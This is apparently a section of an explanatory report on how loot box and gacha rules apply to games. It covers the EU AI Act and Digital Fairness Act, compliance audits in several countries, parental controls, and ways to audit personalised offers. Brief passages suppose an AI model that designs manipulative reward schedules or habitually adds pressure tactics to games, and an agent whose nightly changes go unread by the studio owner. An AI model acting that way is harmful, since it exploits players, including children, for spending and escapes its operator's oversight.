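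Guidelines do not bind courts, but they show what the Commission would pursue. The example also assumes that the game is highly addictive. For a real game, a regulator would have to prove significant harm, and the evidence on harm is mostly correlations from surveys. A system that lifts play by ten rounds a month, as the easier boards did in the puzzle game, probably would not meet that standard. The ban on exploitation does not protect Tom, an employed adult with no particular vulnerability. He would need to rely on the ban on manipulation, and an offer with published odds and a visible deadline is hard to describe as deceptive.

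In separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system, the Commission placed some long-established methods outside the AI Act, including logistic regression, which is commonly used to predict which players will quit. A company could therefore use a simple formula to time its offers for moments when a child is vulnerable and argue that Article 5 doesn't apply, though consumer law still would.

### Whether any rule covers the tool that designs the game

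A studio might ask an AI model to design a gacha shop, including its odds, guarantee and deadline, and then copy the design into its game. The finished shop would contain a random number, a table and a counter, none of which is an AI system. Article 5 covers AI that acts on people, so it probably doesn't cover a harsh reward schedule that AI wrote in advance, even if the effect on a child is the same as in the Commission's example. The ban could apply if the model stays connected and adjusts the odds for each child during play.

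The Digital Fairness Act would fill much of this gap. It covers the company that sells to consumers, however that company arrived at its design. Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to manipulate, whether or not anyone intended them to, so the studio owner who never read the agent's changes would be responsible. The shop could still lawfully sell to Tom with the later guarantee if it disclosed the guarantee, but showing him the offer just after narrow defeats might be unlawful.

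The tool's vendor sells to studios, but the proposed law governs dealings between businesses and consumers. Gambling laws likewise apply to whoever runs the game, and a code generator does not run it. Sibony and colleagues still want to examine questions about AI agents, including whether the proposed text protects consumers well enough when agents are involved.

Developers of the most capable models also have duties under the AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks to assess. This risk concerns influence on large populations or important decisions. A loot box in one game is far below that scale, but a model that tends to add pressure tactics to thousands of games might reach it. Nobody appears to have tested that argument.

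AI characters that talk to players are also poorly covered. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. An early version of the bill addressed gambling-like mechanics directly by requiring companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. The final law also exempts video game characters if they talk only about the game and avoid subjects such as self-harm and sex. A character that hints it has more to say, and then mentions a new outfit, could stay within that exemption.

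## Studies of whether the rules work

A rule on loot boxes can fail because companies ignore it, or because players spend as before even when companies obey it. Researchers have tested compliance in several countries by downloading games and checking them against the rules. They know far less about whether the rules reduce spending or harm.

### How researchers audit games

Leon Xiao, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, has worked on most of these audits. They usually cover the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in one country, and a researcher spends an hour on each game, taking screenshots of any paid loot boxes.

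Auditing the top 100 games takes few resources, but it may overstate the industry's compliance. Xiao and Lund point out that the top 100 changes slowly, so each audit includes games that earlier audits publicly criticised, and some of their makers then fixed the problem. Compliance is probably lower among less popular games.

Xiao has declared that since October 2024 he has been a paid consultant to the company that carried out the UK government's study of loot box protections. He has also complained to the British advertising regulator about individual games and argues for stricter laws. These interests don't invalidate his counts, since anyone can open the same game and look for the odds, and he and Lund registered their method in advance. But the audits and the government's study are not fully independent of each other, so a repeat by an unconnected team would be valuable.

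### Belgium's ban

Belgium's ban should be easy to audit because any paid loot box breaks it. Yet in mid-2022, four years after the regulator declared loot boxes illegal, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold them or were social casino games. In Britain, which had no ban, the comparable share in 2021 was 77%, counting only games with loot boxes.

Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues (2026) then checked whether companies were also advertising such games to Belgians, in *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep a public archive of their adverts that shows which countries and age groups saw each one. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers searched Meta's archive, which covers Facebook and Instagram, for 372 games known to contain loot boxes or casino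 mechanics.

Researchers found advertisements for 172 of the games in Belgium and 174 in the Netherlands, which had no active rules against loot boxes. Belgium's ban therefore made almost no difference to where companies advertised, though one company excluded Belgium from its campaign.

The researchers sampled up to ten recent advertisements per game, 1,574 in total. Their combined reach in Belgium was more than 4.5 million, counting a person once for each advertisement they saw. The most widely seen advertisement, for *Harry Potter: Puzzles & Spells*, reached nearly 400,000 accounts, equal to 3.4% of the country's population.

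Some of this advertising may have been legal, because the researchers took their list of games from earlier studies and a few companies have removed loot boxes from their Belgian versions. EA's football games were on the list, for example, although EA stopped selling *FIFA*'s paid currency in Belgium in 2019. The researchers also argue that advertising a game with illegal loot boxes is an offence even if the advertisement shows only the game's story, but they cite no court ruling on that point.

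### Odds disclosure in China and South Korea

Xiao and Park describe surface-level compliance with China's 2017 disclosure law as nearly perfect among the highest-grossing games. But many companies put the odds where players would struggle to find them. Closer checks showed that games often published odds for their main loot boxes but not for minor ones, which the law also covers.

South Korea relied on its games industry to regulate itself from 2017 until a disclosure law took effect on 22 March 2024. Xiao and Park took their list of games that day and examined the games over the following weeks. Of the 90 games with loot boxes, 76 (84.4%) disclosed odds.

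Nobody can calculate how much the law changed compliance, because there was no independent audit before it took effect. The industry's own regulator had consistently reported compliance above 90%, but it was reporting on the industry it belonged to. Xiao and Park also used their own sample and method, so their lower figure does not establish that the law made compliance worse.

Xiao and Park's claim that the law works better than self-regulation therefore rests on comparisons with other countries. In the UK, *What are the odds?* found disclosures in 64.0% of 75 games with loot boxes in 2021, when Apple's store rules required them but no specific law did. The gap of 20 percentage points between the two countries is too large to explain by chance in samples of this size, but it could reflect the three years between the audits or differences between the markets. The Korean audit also began on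 the law's first day, so some companies may have been late to comply rather than refusing to.

Xiao and Park's account of enforcement is better supported. South Korean officials monitor games, follow up on players' complaints, and have fined several companies for false or misleading odds.

### The British industry's own principles

Ukie's July 2023 guidance set out 11 principles, which companies had a year to adopt. Some are hard to measure, such as a promise of more lenient refunds when a child has spent money without a parent's knowledge. Xiao and Lund tested three that an outsider can check. Under these, companies should stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent, tell people before they download a game that it contains loot boxes, and publish the odds.

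The researchers took one list of 100 games in January 2024 and another on 18 July, the day the one-year period ended. Whenever a game asked for their age, they answered 17. None of the games with loot boxes asked for a parent's consent. Only 23.5% of them disclosed that they had loot boxes, always in places that were hard to find, and 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found.

| Country and year of sample | Source of the rule | What counted as complying | Share of games |
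|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2022 | Gambling law | No paid loot boxes or casino games | 18% |
| China, 2020 | Disclosure law | Odds published | Nearly all |
| South Korea, 2024 | Disclosure law | Odds published | 84.4% |
| UK, 2021 | Apple's store rules | Odds published | 64.0% |
| UK, 2024 | Industry principles | Odds published for every loot box found | 8.6% |
| UK, 2024 | Industry principles | Loot boxes disclosed before download | 23.5% |
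| UK, 2024 | Industry principles | Parent's consent sought | 0% |

*The Belgian share is of all 100 games, some of which never had loot boxes. The other shares are of games with loot boxes.*

A game that disclosed odds for its main loot box but not for a minor one could pass in 2021 and fail in 2024, so the drop from 64.0% to 8.6% does not mean that British games got worse.

The industry can also object to the 0% figure. Ukie points to the parental controls and spending limits that consoles and phones offer for all purchases. A parent who has switched on purchase approval already approves or rejects every loot box purchase, and an audit of in-game consent requests would not detect this. But such controls help only if a parent has set them up, and the government wanted the block to be the default.

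Xiao and Lund also tested enforcement. In June 2024 they sent their first results to the organisations concerned and asked for stricter enforcement. They gave Ukie and Apple evidence about the games that broke the rules and asked for the removal of any that did not change. All of those games were still breaking the rules months later.

### What British parents and children reported

The UK government's own study of whether the principles worked, *Understanding player experiences of loot box protections*, came out alongside the four-point plan in December 2026. According to *Lootboxes* (2026), a summary by PUBLIC, the company that ran the study, it had four parts: a survey of 2,331 adults, a survey of 2,493 pupils, 20 remote sessions with individual participants, and an examination of 20 games.

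The share of children who paid for loot boxes or other random rewards may be well below the reported 45%. Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026) says the figure represents 1,127 pupils aged 11 to 17 who said they had bought loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency in the past year. Premium currency also buys outfits and battle passes, so a pupil who bought coins for a fixed-price outfit could count. Xiao and Park report that surveys by other Western European governments have put the share of teenagers who paid for random rewards above 20%.

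The pupils were also a convenience sample, meaning the researchers surveyed schools they could reach rather than a random selection. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that figure does not apply here because nobody knows how far the participating schools differ from the rest.

The parents came from the research firm Ipsos's UK KnowledgePanel. About a third had never heard of loot boxes or the currency used to buy them, while 83.8% knew of some way to require an adult's approval for purchases. Many parents therefore knew they could require approval but didn't know about one of the main things they might want to restrict. Approval from such parents is not the informed permission the government wants.

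Far fewer parents said their children bought loot boxes than the children's answers suggest. Secret spending may explain part of the gap, since 77.9% of the pupils who had spent money said the money was their own. But the two surveys covered different families, and parents who have never heard of loot boxes cannot report a purchase. Surveying parents and children from the same households would show how much parents miss.

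In the last part of the study, researchers played 20 popular mobile and PC games for two hours each and found paid loot boxes in 13, eight of them on phones. Only two of the eight phone games gave odds for every loot box found. Most games grouped the odds by rarity, a format that raised bids in the lottery experiments. The researchers found no way to request a refund inside the game in five of the eight. Apple's store mentioned paid random items for four of the eight, and Google's for six. Eight games are too few for a reliable percentage, but the results agree with Xiao and Lund's larger audit.

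The fieldwork ended in April 2025, so it predates PEGI's new ratings. The results appeared 20 months later. In March 2026 a minister was still promising to publish them, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). The industry's plan is due next, in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress is slow, according to Tupikova's *UK Loot Box Plan* (2026).

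### Whether parental controls are usable

British policy relies heavily on parental controls. *Behavioural audit of parental controls on gaming platforms* (2026), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, examines these controls on four online platforms that children use. The researchers followed the steps a user has to take and compared the design with Ofcom's principles for good practice. According to Ofcom's *Transparency Notice* (2026), they used Ofcom's own accounts and devices, and looked at how easy the tools were to find and how well they informed users.

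Auditors can establish that a spending limit is four menus deep, but this kind of audit doesn't measure how many parents give up before reaching it, because the auditors are paid to find it.

Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families about the internet, reported in *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026) that there were many more tools than in 2023 and that users could find and switch them on more quickly. Some parents noticed an improvement. Others were still frustrated because the tools differ between services and important settings are easy to miss. Parents also get little notice when the tools change.

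Adding more safety tools does not necessarily improve protection. Research by the children's rights group 5Rights and the London School of Economics, covering 70 platforms, found that large technology companies had replaced some built-in protections with optional ones such as parental controls. According to 5Rights' *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety*, the research identified weak enforcement as a main cause.

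### Why companies do not comply

Weak enforcement explains most of the failures. The Belgian regulator lacks the staff and money to pursue hundreds of games, and both it and a former justice minister have admitted that the ban is hard to enforce. Ukie has no power to punish anyone. Apple can remove a game from its store, but it takes a commission of 15% to 30% on every loot box sold there, so it would lose money by enforcing its own rules.

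A law also needs a meaningful penalty, as South Korea shows. A company there that fails to publish its odds commits a crime only if it ignores an official order to correct the problem. The fine is then at most ₩20 million (about $14,500), although the law also allows up to two years in prison. Nexon was fined 580 times that maximum over *MapleStory*, under other rules.

Rules are harder to enforce against foreign companies. Before the law, South Korea's industry regulator published a monthly list of games that did not disclose their odds. The foreign-made games *Apex Legends*, *Dota 2* and *Brawl Stars* stayed on it for years, *Dota 2* for more than five. But being based abroad explains only part of the problem, since Nexon is Korean.

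Making app stores responsible would be more practical, because a government can deal with two stores more easily than with hundreds of studios. Xiao and colleagues recommend this for Belgium, where an Antwerp court confirmed in January 2025, in a case against Apple, that paid loot boxes are illegal gambling.

Some companies disclose the odds in a way that does little to help players. Players probably won't open three menus to read them, but the company has still met its formal duty. Regulators can prevent this by specifying where the odds must appear, for example beside the button that buys the draw.

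Companies can also change the product, as Blizzard did in China by giving loot boxes away with purchases of in-game currency. Others have turned to battle passes, which rules on random items do not cover. South Korea's law regulates three categories of random item, including the classic loot box, to limit such moves.

At least 13.3% of Flemish teenagers who open paid loot boxes admitted to evading Belgium's restrictions, for example by using software that makes a phone appear to be in another country. Most teenagers would not have needed to, because most of the popular games still sold loot boxes openly.

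### Whether spending or harm fell

The audits show whether companies obeyed the rules, but there is very little evidence on whether the rules reduce overspending and gambling problems, as governments intend. Xiao and Park write that no government tested odds disclosure before requiring it, and they know of no published research on whether players understand the figures.

The best available evidence is a survey of Chinese players who had seen published odds. About 20% said they spent less as a result, about 10% said they spent more, and the rest reported no change. These answers are self-reported, and there were no purchase records to check them against.

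The net effect on spending also depends on who the 10% are. Suppose that among 100 players, 20 cut their monthly spending by $5 each and 10 raise theirs by $20 each. Total monthly spending rises by $100, even though twice as many players cut back as spend more. This could happen if heavy spenders see that the odds are better than they feared.

Most companies ignored Belgium's ban, so it provides little evidence of what a ban would do if companies followed it. The closest evidence is the small survey of *Heroes of the Storm* players, which concerns one company's decision rather than a law.

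A badly enforced rule could do harm, because parents who believe that loot boxes are banned, or that a label would warn them, may stop checking what their children buy. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Researchers could estimate the effect of a rule by comparing changes in two countries:

effect = (spending after − spending before, with the rule) − (spending after − spending before, without it)

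If average monthly spending on loot boxes falls from $10 to $8 per player in a country that introduces a rule, and from $10 to $9 in a similar country that doesn't, the rule's estimated effect is −$2 − (−$1) = −$1 per player. Subtracting the change in the second country removes the effect of anything that changed spending equally in both, such as players moving to new games. The estimate is sound only if spending would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the rule.

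South Korea's law offered a good opportunity for this comparison because companies had a year's notice and already held the purchase records. Researchers need such records and have to start before a rule takes effect, so Xiao and Park want new laws to require companies to supply data and to set aside money for independent evaluation. Comparing answers to gambling questionnaires instead of spending would measure harm more directly.

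### Auditing a game that differs for every player

Researchers have not published an audit of a game in which generative AI produces offers for individual players. The problems described here are inferences from existing audits and from what companies and their critics say about personalisation.

Frequent changes to popular games would be a bigger problem for auditors than the speed at which new games come out. If an AI agent rewrites a game's offers every night, an auditor's screenshots are out of date before anyone can publish them. Checking every new game would also be difficult. At an hour each, the 181,000 mobile games that ATTN Economy counted in six months would keep more than 200 full-time staff busy for six months, and Xiao and Lund needed months for just 100 games. But most new games have few players, and an auditor who covers the top few hundred covers most of the spending.

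Personalised offers would be harder to audit, because an audit relies on the auditor seeing what other players see. If Omolewa is right that *Royal Kingdom* charges past payers more to continue a level, a researcher with a new account and no purchases would record only the lower price. Xiao's method uses that kind of account. An auditor would need many accounts with different ages, habits and spending histories, and the software might still treat them differently from real players.

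Checking whether published odds are true is expensive even when everyone gets the same odds. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting that an item's real probability differs from its published probability p by an amount d, an auditor needs about this many draws:

n ≈ 8 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the game claims 1% and the true rate is 0.8%, the test needs 19,800 draws. At $2 a draw, that costs nearly $40,000 for one item in one game. This calculation ignores any pity rule. If the odds also vary between players, 20 testers who make 990 draws each can estimate only the average of their odds. The company could give worse odds to a few heavy spenders, and the test would miss it. In the Nexon case, internal documents revealed the deception.

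Regulators would therefore need data from inside the company. The Digital Services Act's advertising archive is a useful model, because it let Xiao and colleagues see which age groups each advertisement reached without having an account in any of those groups. A similar archive for games could record every offer, its price and odds, and the kinds of player who received it, without naming anyone.

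Ofcom is considering a more direct method for social media. *Protecting children online*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes powers under the UK's Online Safety Act that could let Ofcom remotely observe how a platform's systems work. Ofcom wants to use them to check how platforms protect children from harmful content. A regulator would probably need new legislation to use them to monitor prices in a game's shop.

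Simple rules would be easier to enforce than subtle ones. If a game may not sell random draws to children, one screenshot of such an offer on a child's account proves a breach, however much the offers vary. A rule against exploiting a player's weaknesses requires evidence of why the software chose that offer for that player, which only the company's records could provide. Companies could falsify those records, so regulators would have to compare a sample of them with what volunteers' phones had shown.
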